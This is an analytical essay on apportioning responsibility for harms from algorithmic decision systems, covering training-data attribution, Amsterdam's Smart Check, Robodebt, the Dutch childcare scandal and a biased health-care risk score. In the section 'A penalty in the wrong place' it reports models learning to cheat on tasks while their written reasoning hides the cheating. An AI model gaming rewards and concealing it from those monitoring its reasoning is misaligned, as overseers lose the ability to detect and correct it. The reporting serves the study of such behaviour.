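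In one check, Zhang and colleagues gave wrong labels to 500 of 10,000 images of handwritten digits, and the updates that used those images correctly scored as harmful. They then tested the method on models trained in three stages on different data. They retrained the models without each stage in turn and compared the results with their estimates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the results and estimates rose and fell exactly together from one test item to the next.

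| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising blond hair in photographs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Recognising toxic online comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Recognising an enlarged heart in X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

Most of these correlations are high, but a high correlation does not mean the estimates are the right size. Estimates that were all twice the true effect would still have a correlation of 1 with it. Such estimates would be good enough to find a suspect stage, but not to decide whether it accounts for 30 or 60 per cent of a harm.

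The experiment with photographs shows how a developer might use the method. Hair colour correlates with gender in these pictures, so a model that learns to recognise blond hair may rely on gender. Zhang and colleagues divided the training into ten stages, found the two that contributed most to this association, and retrained without them. The probability the model assigned to the person's gender fell by about 11 per cent. This confirms that the scores gave the correct direction of the effect, but the modest fall suggests that other stages had taught much of the same association.

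Recording the updates made full training of the smaller image models three to six times slower. When the developer was fine-tuning a small part of a language model, recording added 10 to 20 per cent to the training time, although the later calculations could take longer than the fine-tuning itself. The largest language model timed had 410 million parameters, far fewer than a leading model today. Zhang and colleagues describe the method's use on large-scale models as an open question.

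The possible error also grows exponentially with the number of updates after a stage. The method is therefore least reliable for early stages such as pretraining, which uses most of a language model's training data. It worked less well when Zhang and colleagues spread deliberately corrupted images evenly through the training, because the batches were then all similar. It also needs detailed training records, which an outside investigator can get only from the developer.

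A benefits agency would want to know how the model would have behaved if its training data had been cleaned. Even a perfect estimate of the effect of skipping a training stage would measure something slightly different, because skipping a stage removes everything the model learned in it, good and bad, while cleaning the data replaces bad lessons with better ones. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the scores as proof of individual fault, since a stage also reflects earlier choices about collecting and labelling data.

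### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam cleaned its data, in a sense, and then tested Smart Check on real people. The model picked out welfare applications for investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports that the model was trained on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics of each application, none of them gender, nationality or age.

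The first version still treated groups differently. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports, used results the city calculated from its own records. In a test on applications from 2021 and 2022, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 per cent more often than Dutch citizens. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

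The city responded by reweighting the training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among applications that had not. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group. Because the type of algorithm stayed the same, comparing the two models comes close to an experiment on the data. However, the comparison measures only the gap between the groups, which can close because one group is wrongly flagged less often or because the other is wrongly flagged more often.

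The city then ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications in 2023. (Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August, while the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, says April to July.) Bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. It also led to more investigations, which it was meant to reduce, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The city ended the project that November.

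Part of the reversal could be chance. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the men and 18.3 per cent of the women. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in 13 even if the model's underlying rate of wrongful flags were the same for both.

If the reversal was real, the training data and the model alone cannot explain it, because the city had finalised both before the pilot. The applicants and the staff's working conditions had changed. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess wrong flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people on benefits. A higher threshold would have reduced wrong flags, but Lighthouse Reports finds the reversed bias harder to explain. Nobody can say how much of the harm the data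 caused without knowing why the bias reversed.

Caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others, which was the opposite of the first model's bias, so the model did not simply copy their prejudice. The reversal may have arisen because caseworkers investigated many honest Dutch applicants and found nothing, which filled the training data with harmless Dutch cases and made Dutch applicants look safer than they were. Biased records can therefore push a model's errors in either direction, depending on whether the bias affected whom officials investigated or what they concluded.

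### A penalty in the wrong place

Some flaws come from the training process rather than from the data or the model's basic structure. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a mistake Google made during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Google meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well.

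*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these figures from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any model Google released. As training went on, terms related to cheating became 61 per cent less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of cheats that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of cheats also rose by 26 per cent, unmentioned cheats rose from about 11 to about 46 for every 100 cheats at the start of training.

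Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty could not reach the reasoning, and mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant there. This is good evidence that the misplaced penalty caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in cheating, because the quoted passage does not give the amount of cheating in the comparison run, and models may learn to cheat more during training anyway.

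This cause fits under neither "data" nor "model", because retraining on cleaner data would not have removed it and inspecting the architecture would not have found it. Analysts therefore need a third category for training settings. If all three belong to the same developer, the distinction affects what to repair but not which company is responsible.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a similar effect from a deliberately chosen training setting. In its experiments, some models were trained with a penalty for drifting too far from their earlier version. These models still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning made it look as if they were solving the task honestly. Models trained without the penalty reasoned openly about cheating and showed more bad behaviour on other tests. Whether the penalty counts as a cause of harm or a protection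 therefore depends on whether we judge it by the honesty of the models' reasoning or by their behaviour on other tests.

### Is bias a data problem?

People often describe bias in AI as "a data problem". Sennay Ghebreab, who directs an AI laboratory at the University of Amsterdam, defended this view to the reporters who investigated Smart Check, arguing that models built from historical data will end up with historical biases. In the second invented example he would be largely right, since clean data would prevent 60 per cent of the losses. But correcting the scores would prevent 70 per cent, so calling the bias a design problem would be just as accurate.

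Design also affects how much harm the same records do. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits and, partway through, cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value, which made each update smaller. Data used after the cut had a smaller effect on the finished model. A developer's settings can therefore amplify or dampen a flaw in the records, as can a threshold or the choice of what the model should predict.

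Some disparities would remain even with perfect data. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants in one group have made serious errors, compared with 20 of 100 in another. A model catches three quarters of the errors in both groups and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the applicants who made none. In the first group it flags 30 people correctly and 6 wrongly, so 17 per cent of its flags are wrong. In the second it flags 15 correctly and 8 wrongly, so 35 per cent are wrong. The model is fair if judged by its error rates, which are the same in both groups, but unfair if judged by the share of its flags that are wrong, so somebody has to decide which measure matters more.

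Amsterdam had to choose which error rate to equalise between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants when it developed Smart Check. Among applicants who did not warrant investigation, the first version flagged 44 per cent of those without Dutch nationality and 26 per cent of those with it. But a larger share of its flags were wrong for Dutch applicants (40 per cent) than for non-Dutch applicants (33 per cent). The city chose to equalise a third measure, the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

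The phrase "data problem" is most useful when somebody can get better data. A benefits agency whose investigators have always concentrated on one group has no record of what they would have found in other groups, and reweighting the existing data cannot supply that information. The agency could start to collect it by investigating a random sample of claims. A developer usually cannot order those investigations, but it can correct the scores or refuse to supply the model until the agency has better records.

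## Counting institutions and other upstream conditions

Budgets, laws and targets influence whom a benefits agency investigates, and investigators rarely set them. These conditions are often the same for every agency in a country, which makes their effects hard to measure, because most of the methods described so far compare people or places that have a factor with others that lack it.

### Causes that everyone shares

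In the 1980s, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that the more widespread a cause is, the less it explains who gets a disease. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers comparing people with and without lung cancer would find only differences in susceptibility and conclude that it was a genetic disease.

Rose distinguished the causes of individual cases from the causes of incidence, the rate at which new cases arise in a population. Genes may explain much of why one London civil servant has higher blood pressure than another, but they are unlikely to explain why high blood pressure was common among London civil servants and absent among Kenyan nomads. That difference suggests something that affects whole populations.

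Suppose no benefits agency in one country offers a quick appeal. Half of all claims go to agencies with a flawed model and half to agencies with a sound one. The harm this time is a wrongly stopped payment that the agency has not restored within a month. A neighbouring country is identical except that its agencies offer quick appeals.

| Harms per 1,000 claims | Sound model | Flawed model | Average |
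|---|---|---|---|
| No quick appeal | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Quick appeal | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A researcher who studies only the first country will find that the flawed model triples the risk and explains all the differences between agencies. Repairing it everywhere would reduce the average from 8 harms to 4, so its population attributable fraction is 50 per cent. This figure is correct. Quick appeals would prevent more harms, reducing the average from 8 to 2, a fraction of 75 per cent, but in this study the 4 harms that remain after the repair look like background that nobody could have prevented.

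Average shares also depend on which countries the data cover. With data from both countries, the flawed model gets 31 per cent, the missing appeals 56 per cent and the background 13 per cent. With data from the first country alone, the model and the background would get half each.

A shared condition can also do more harm than a severe but rare flaw. In Rose's example of Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had the lowest risk of having an affected child, but there were so many of them that they had half of the affected children. Mothers aged 40 and over had only 13 per cent. If just 5 per cent of claims in the first country went through the flawed model, the average would be 4.4 harms per 1,000 claims. Repairing the model would prevent 0.4 of them, and quick appeals would prevent 3.3.

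Rose advised looking for differences between populations or changes within one over time. Countries differ in many ways besides their appeal rules, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than comparing similar agencies within one country. A natural experiment, such as one region introducing quick appeals before another, would be better.

### Proximal and distal causes

Epidemiologists often call institutional causes "distal" or "upstream", and causes close to the harm "proximal". Krieger, who objects to making causes add up to 100 per cent, also wants to abandon "proximal" and "distal". According to Ross and Kendler's summary in *Proximal and Distal Causes in Medicine*, she thinks the words confuse distance in space, order in time and causal strength, and encourage people to assume that the closest cause is the most powerful. She would rather talk about levels, pathways and power.

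Appeal rules can be upstream in one sense but not in another. A parliament may have written them decades before a claim, but they affect the claimant only after a payment has stopped, which is after the model has acted.

Ross and Kendler accept many of Krieger's criticisms but want to keep the words "proximal" and "distal" and use them more carefully. They argue that a social cause can be distal, parallel or proximal. At the agency, a savings target is distal if it leads managers to drop human checks. Short deadlines for sending documents act in parallel with an inflated score, since neither causes the other. A rule that stops payment when the score is high is proximal, although it is as much a part of the institution as the savings target.

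They also reject the assumption that proximal causes are always better targets. For example, limits on the marketing and availability of alcohol reduce alcoholism more effectively than treating individuals does.

### Harm by a new route

In 1964, the sociologist Charles Kadushin argued that lower-class Americans were no more likely than others to develop disease. Better sanitation, immunisation and living standards had removed most of the known links between poverty and illness. But the association persisted, and by some measures grew. In *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease*, Link and Phelan (1995) explain that new links had replaced the old ones. Smoking, for instance, became more common among poorer people only in the 1960s, as better-off people became more likely to quit.

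Link and Phelan call a condition of this kind a fundamental cause. It involves resources, such as money, knowledge, power and social connections, that help people avoid many risks. Phelan and Link (2015) point out that richer people can stay away from areas with cholera and also get better treatment for heart disease, so removing one risk does not remove their advantage.

A benefits claimant with time, documents and a lawyer can challenge a typing error as well as an inflated score. If the agency repairs its model, claimants without those resources will probably still lose the most from its next faulty tool. Link and Phelan add that this pattern requires risks, knowledge or remedies to keep changing. Otherwise, closing each route from scarce resources to harm would steadily weaken the association between them. Agencies and companies replace AI systems often enough to meet this requirement.

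A savings target is a different kind of upstream condition because it is a pressure on officials rather than a resource claimants hold. It fits a broader idea that Link and Phelan take from the sociologist Stanley Lieberson, that a "basic cause" keeps its effect because when one mechanism declines, another takes over. An agency that loses its model but keeps its savings target may adopt a cruder rule instead.

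### When a clerk would have done the same

Sometimes an existing process would have caused much of the same harm without the model. Suppose the model wrongly stops 10 payments in March, and a clerk with an old checklist would have stopped 8 of them by June. Over the year, removing the model would have prevented only 2 of the 10 losses, even though its scores led to all of them.

Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, use two terms for this difference. All 10 losses are "etiologic" cases, because the model was necessary for each to happen when it did. Only 2 are "excess" cases, because only those claimants would otherwise have kept their payments all year. A comparison of yearly losses with and without the model would show only the 2 excess cases. If the clerk would have stopped all 10 payments, the comparison would show no effect from the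 model.

In this example, the model pre-empts the clerk. Philosophers call it over-determination when two sufficient causes are completed at the same moment, as when two programs flag the same claim in one overnight run. Removing either program alone would change neither the outcome nor its timing.

Redundancy is more common when two routes share a component. Gatto and Campbell suppose that each component other than the exposure is present in 40 per cent of people. If one route needs one such component and another needs two different ones, 6.4 per cent of exposed people complete both routes. If the second route instead needs the first route's component and one other, 16 per cent complete both.

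At the agency, a savings target could be the shared component. Suppose that without it, managers would have used neither the model nor the checklist, and only 1 of the 10 claimants would have lost a payment. Removing the target would prevent 90 per cent of the losses, removing the model 20 per cent and removing the checklist none. A regulator should therefore expect banning the model alone to prevent few of the losses. But pointing to the clerk's checklist is a weak excuse for the model's faults, because an agency that used the checklist could point to the model in the same way.

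### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm an institution can do with almost no model. The scheme, which began with pilots in 2015, tried to recover overpaid benefits using a calculation that was little more than division. Catherine Holmes led the royal commission that investigated it, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints her overview.

The system compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income recipients had declared to the benefits department. If the figures differed and the recipient did not explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period. That period was often a whole year, even for people who had worked only part of it. Any fortnight in which the averaged income was too high counted as an overpayment.

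Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second half, when they claimed benefits. Averaging this over the year gives an income of A$500 in each of the 26 fortnights. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The person would be billed A$2,600, plus a 10 per cent penalty, although they owed nothing.

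Before Robodebt, officials used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. They reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting recipients and, if necessary, employers. Under Robodebt, the department treated unconfirmed tax data as enough to raise a debt, and recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notifications a week. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

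In the pilots, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact, so the department could have expected averaging to produce most of the debts. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

Several safeguards failed. In 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might conflict with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. The 2015 proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary. The Ombudsman examined the scheme in 2017 but did not publicly question its legal basis. A tribunal cancelled individual debts because averaging could not prove them, but the department applied the rulings only to those cases. In August 2018, a law firm concluded in draft advice that the method was unlawful. Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it,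 and the government kept raising debts by averaging alone for another 15 months.

The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. *Accountability and justice*, which called for the royal commission, estimates that the scheme raised illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), the total cost to the government has passed A$2.4 billion. Both headcounts are of people with unlawful debts. Some of these people had been overpaid, and nobody knows how many owed nothing.

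Holmes called income averaging "patently unreliable", but she attributed the scale and duration of the harm mostly to institutional causes. She pointed to the pursuit of savings, haste, indifference to the law, dishonesty and ineffective oversight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) makes 57 recommendations. Two come from its chapter on automated decisions, and 13 concern government lawyers and their advice.

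The scheme's history supports her emphasis. In 2015, officials ran a manual version that also raised debts when people did not reply, so the practice did not depend on automation, which mainly allowed it to spread.

The effect of any single safeguard is harder to judge. If the department had accepted the lawyers' objection in 2014, most of the debts would never have existed. But officials avoided that objection by leaving averaging out of the proposal, and when the Ombudsman asked questions in 2017, they produced new advice supporting averaging. While the pressure for savings remained, they might have bypassed another safeguard too. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that the reforms since then better protect individual rights but do little about the structural sources of such harm.

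### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved both a trained model and an exceptionally harsh rule. The tax authority paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare, and parents had to pay the rest. If a family could not prove that it had paid its full share, the authority often reclaimed the entire benefit for the year. Many families had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

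From 2013, a self-learning model gave applications a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. The model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an input, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childcare agency of fraud, without first establishing what each family had done.

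The model influenced whom officials checked, and the all-or-nothing rule determined how much a family lost. Suppose a family received €10,000 and could not prove that it had paid the last €500 of its own part, so the rule reclaimed the full €10,000. If a proportionate rule would have reclaimed €500, the all-or-nothing rule accounts for 95 per cent of the loss. If officials would never have checked the family without its high score, the model accounts for 100 per cent. But the model cannot account for losses from before 2013, or for those of families whom officials found by other means.

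Rose's argument also applies here. Because the rule covered everyone, comparing families in the Netherlands would show how nationality affected who lost money, but not what effect the rule had.

A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed all three branches of the state. Parliament had passed a law that made too little allowance for hardship, ministers and officials had pursued fraud without assessing families individually, and the highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing approach until 2019. The tax authority had also failed to act on a 2017 warning from one of its lawyers. The government resigned in January 2021. An early estimate put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the authorities have since recognised many more.

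### Institutions as an excuse

Blaming an institution can let the organisations within it avoid blame. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* describes four studies in which one person told another to do something that killed a victim. Participants tended to see the person who carried out the act as more of a cause than the instigator, but blamed that person less if the instigator had strongly intended the harm. If people judge organisations the same way, a developer or deployer could benefit from drawing attention to a ministry's bad intentions.

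Rose's argument also limits this excuse, because a condition that all organisations share cannot explain why some do worse than others. In the country without quick appeals, agencies with a sound model caused 4 harms per 1,000 claims and agencies with a flawed one caused 12. The lack of quick appeals raised both figures, but it cannot explain the 8 additional harms per 1,000 claims at agencies with a flawed model.

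The opposite mistake is to focus on whoever is easiest to see. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) object to blaming individual users for harms that depend on corporate and government decisions. Their example is companion apps that warn users not to rely on them for advice but lack effective age checks. They accept that users have some responsibility, but cite research on climate change suggesting that attention to individual behaviour often crowds out attention to systemic causes.

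An inquiry can address both institutional failings and individual responsibility. Holmes recommended changes across the government and also referred individuals for possible civil and criminal action. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's call for accountability for those "developing, deploying or operating AI systems". Blaming a single firm can still hide a shared cause, because the same budgets and appeal rules would remain if another supplier replaced that firm's model.

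### Testing an upstream claim

Ross and Kendler quote a 1998 argument by Rothman and others that conclusions about causes become "less secure" the further upstream those causes are. More steps separate an upstream cause from the harm, and other factors can interfere at each step. Testing an upstream cause also requires a specific change, such as abolishing a savings target while keeping the same staff and software.

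One way to test whether an institution's policies contribute to a harm is to fix one cause and see whether another replaces it. Suppose two similar agencies each wrongly stop 10 payments per 1,000 claims, then repair their models, which reduces the figure to 2. One agency keeps its savings target and the other drops it. If the figure rises to 8 at the first agency because of a new checklist but stays at 2 at the second, the target is probably causing the harm. If it stays at 2 at both, the model was the main problem. Researchers have to count all wrongly stopped payments, because a count of the model's errors would miss those caused by the checklist.

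*No Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality among Catholic Monks* (Schmitz, Lazarevič and Luy, 2024) describes three more tests, from earlier research on health inequality, of whether resources protect people. If they do, the gap between rich and poor should be larger for preventable diseases and should widen when a new means of prevention appears. When researchers randomly assign people to a health programme, those with more resources should also benefit more. For AI, researchers could check whether well-resourced claimants avoid mainly the errors that an appeal can correct, or whether they gain most from a new appeals website.

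Schmitz and colleagues ran a fourth test in a setting where everyone had similar resources. They studied 2,421 German monks born between 1840 and 1959, who shared housing, food and medical care. Monks with university degrees did not live significantly longer than those without higher education in any generation. This fits the theory, although the study could have missed a small difference, and men who enter monasteries may be unusual. A benefits agency could run a similar test by giving every claimant an adviser and an automatic review. The gap between richer and poorer claimants should then shrink, whichever tool made the error.

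Some evidence goes against the theory. Schmitz and colleagues cite findings that mortality inequalities are not always larger in countries with more economic inequality. The researchers who reported them suggest that mechanisms outside the theory may offset the expected pattern. Generous welfare systems, for example, may reduce income differences but leave differences in social and cultural resources. That may be true, but a claim about upstream causes that can explain any result after the fact is little help in apportioning harm. Anyone who blames an institution should state in advance which result would count against the claim.

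Experiments can also mislead because, as Link and Phelan warn, assigning an exposure removes the social conditions that would normally determine it. A trial that pays for extra reviewers can show that human review protects claimants, but not that an agency with a savings target would keep paying for it. Internal documents can help show whether it would. In Robodebt, they revealed how officials had handled legal objections, which no comparison of debt rates could have shown.

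## A documented case worked through: the health-care risk score

The inquiries into Robodebt and the Dutch scandal established much about who did what but could not measure how much harm each fault caused. An American case from the 2010s comes closer to such a measurement. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The researchers had the score's inputs, its predictions, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health, which outsiders rarely get for a system in use.

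American hospitals run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments, so places are expensive and limited. The score predicted what a patient's care would cost in the following year from a year of insurance claims, using age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race. Hospitals took a high predicted cost as a sign of great need. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

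### The harm, the population and the comparison

The harm here is in selection, where a Black patient misses a place in the programme that they would have received if places went to the sickest. Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure how much missing a place worsened anyone's health.

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at one academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. All were insured under contracts in which the hospital bore some of the financial risk of their care. Because many patients appear in more than one year, the data cover 100,009 patient-years, 11.9 per cent of them from Black patients.

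The comparison is with a programme of the same size that selects patients by illness. The study has no data on selection without a score, so it cannot show whether the hospital should have used a score at all.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol in Black patients than in white patients with the same scores. These results are a useful check on the diagnosis counts, which could mislead because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer chances to be diagnosed.

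The score was nevertheless good at its stated task of predicting costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Checking the predictions against the bills would have shown almost no racial bias, only a slight underestimate of Black patients' costs.

The two results are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost more on average, $8,442 against $7,540 for white patients, but they also had more active conditions, 1.90 against 1.20. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Closing that gap would have meant spending about 21 per cent more on them.

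Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swaps at the cut-off to estimate the effect on selection. They replaced a white patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it whenever the Black patient was sicker, and stopped when the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. It also rose at every other cut-off above the 50th percentile, so moving the cut-off would not have solved the problem.

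The often-quoted 46.5 per cent figure is a poor estimate of what a better score would achieve. The simulation used each patient's actual illness in the coming year, which no one could have known in advance. It also moved only Black patients in and white patients out. A programme for the sickest patients of any race would have admitted some sick white patients from below the cut-off too, so the share of Black patients would probably have been lower.

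### Assigning the findings

The developer chose to predict cost. To isolate the effect of that choice, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new scores in the same way on the same patients, changing only the target. They then looked at the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores.

| Target of prediction | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
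|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. It also made the score worse at finding expensive patients, which helps explain why the developer chose cost, since the programmes were partly meant to save money. Predicting cost was standard across the industry. A Society of Actuaries review measured the accuracy of ten widely used scores by how well they predicted cost.

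The developer also chose the inputs. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two scores to predict cost, using an artificial version of the hospital's data released to protect privacy. One score used every available input, and the other left out past costs and demographic details. The smaller score identified more high-need patients and more Black patients at every programme size. Among equally ill patients, past cost partly reflects how easily they get care, so including it makes a score better at predicting cost but worse at identifying illness. The fuller score included race, however, so some of the improvement may have come from removing an input that the commercial score never used.

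The training data's contribution is harder to determine. The cost records were accurate, but they became harmful when the developer used them as a measure of need. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) cites this case under "label bias", which it treats as a property of data. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the bias to the choice of label, but describe the remedy as changing the data given to the algorithm. The disagreement is over names, but if an investigator classifies the prediction target as "data", the data become a major cause and little blame is assigned to the model, even though the same company chose the target either way.

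The deployer set the cut-offs and organised the review. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random at the same rate within each percentile of the score, the share would have been 18.3 per cent. Doctors' judgement and the programme's other rules therefore added at most 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (P = 0.83 in the study's test). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each percentile would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

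Whether the doctors' review helped depends on how we define the harm. Enrolled patients made up 1.3 per cent of the sample and had 3.3 per cent of all active chronic conditions. Enrolling the same number of patients with the highest predicted costs would have covered 4.7 per cent of the conditions, but only 17.2 per cent of those patients would have been Black. The actual selection process therefore enrolled slightly more Black patients than strict selection by cost score would have, but covered considerably less illness. Doctors' decisions were only part of the reason, because enrolment also depended on the patient's clinic, insurance history and whether they lived in a nursing home. Doctors may also have had good reasons to choose patients whom a count of conditions would miss.

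Responsibility for unequal access to care falls on the institution, though the line between institution and deployer is blurred. Every patient had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the cost gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to transport, work and childcare, to distrust of the health system, and to how doctors perceive Black patients. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, in which those with a Black doctor accepted more preventive care. Some of these causes operate inside hospitals, so a hospital can be responsible both for how it uses a score and for part of the inequality in the cost data behind it.

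### A table with missing cells

We can try to divide the shortfall in Black enrolment among three factors (access, target and selection). A full table needs eight cells, one for each combination. "Sickest first" means choosing the patients predicted to have the most active chronic conditions. If the score predicts cost, this choice is made within each percentile of the score.

| Access to care | Score predicts | Selection | Black share of enrolled patients |
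|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | Cost | As the hospital did it | 19.2% (observed) |
| Unequal | Cost | Sickest first | 26.9% (simulated) |
| Unequal | Illness | As the hospital did it | Never observed |
| Unequal | Illness | Sickest first | 29.2% (simulated) |
| Equal | Cost or illness | Either method | Never observed (four cells) |

Only one cell comes from direct observation and two from simulation. The other five are empty.

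The first calculation uses the four cells with unequal access and a standard of 29.2 per cent. With both faults, the shortfall was 10 places in every 100, or about 130 of the roughly 1,300 patient-years of enrolment. With the cost target alone, it would have been 2.3 places in every 100. The hospital's selection method therefore added 7.7 of the 10 places, an attributable fraction of 77 per cent.

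How much of the shortfall is attributed to the cost target depends on a missing figure, the Black share that the hospital's usual process would have produced with an illness score. If that figure were 29.2 per cent, correcting the target alone would remove the whole shortfall, and averaging over both orders of repair would attribute 61.5 per cent to the target and 38.5 per cent to selection. If it were 25 per cent, correcting the target alone would remove 58 per cent of the shortfall, and the average shares would be 40.5 per cent for the target and 59.5 per cent for selection. The target has the larger average share only if the missing figure is above 26.9 per cent.

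There is some reason to expect a lower figure. Under the illness score, Black patients made up 29.2 per cent of the 1.3 per cent of patients with the worst predicted health, but 26.7 per cent of the top 3 per cent. The hospital did not take patients strictly from the top, so an illness score would probably have lost some of its effect in practice. That would make selection the larger cause. This is a guess about how doctors would have responded to a score they never saw, and a hospital could settle it by trying one.

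The two repairs also overlap. To choose the sickest patients within each percentile, the simulated hospital used a prediction of illness that the researchers had built. A real hospital would have had to build or buy one, supplying what the developer had left out. Doctors could have identified some of these patients from their own knowledge, but the observed enrolment shows little sign that they did.

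Another set of figures lets us compare the effect of the cost target with that of unequal access to care. After the study, the score's maker repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost target with an index that combined health and cost reduced this excess to 7,758, so 84 per cent of the excess is attributable to using cost alone as the target.

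Nobody has observed the same patients with equal access. If we assume that equal access would have removed the whole excess under either target, the fraction attributable to access is 100 per cent, and the fractions for target and access add up to 184 per cent. The average shares are 42 per cent for the target and 58 per cent for access. The assumption probably overstates the share of access a little, because the score also slightly underestimated Black patients' costs, which equal access would not have corrected.

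These two calculations cannot be merged into a single division of responsibility among four parties, because one counts places at a hospital and the other counts chronic conditions in a national data set. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) also reports that, in the released data, using cost as a measure of illness misclassified patients at different rates depending on whether they were enrolled in the programme. If enrolment itself changes what a patient costs, the deployer's decisions shape the records that a developer will use for the next version of the score.

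Counting only by race also leaves out some of the harm. Obermeyer (2024) argues in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, written evidence to the US Senate, that the same mechanism disadvantages poorer, rural and less-educated patients, and anyone else who needs more care than they get. A poor white patient who lost a place this way does not appear in either calculation, and may even count as someone the score favoured.

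### Which single change would have been enough?

| Change | Who could make it | Effect on the disparity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict an index of health and cost | Developer | 84% fewer excess conditions | Recalculation on national data |
| Choose the sickest patients within each percentile | Deployer | 77% smaller shortfall in enrolment | Simulation at one hospital |
| Leave past costs and demographics out of the inputs | Developer | More Black patients at every programme size | Artificial version of the hospital's data |
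| Give equal care for equal illness | Hospitals, insurers and government | Probably almost all of it | None |

At least two changes, and probably three, would each have removed most of the disparity. Most of the harm depended on three conditions occurring together: less spending on equally ill Black patients, a score that treated spending as need, and a selection process that did not correct for this. The developer's 84 per cent therefore does not limit everyone else's share to 16 per cent.

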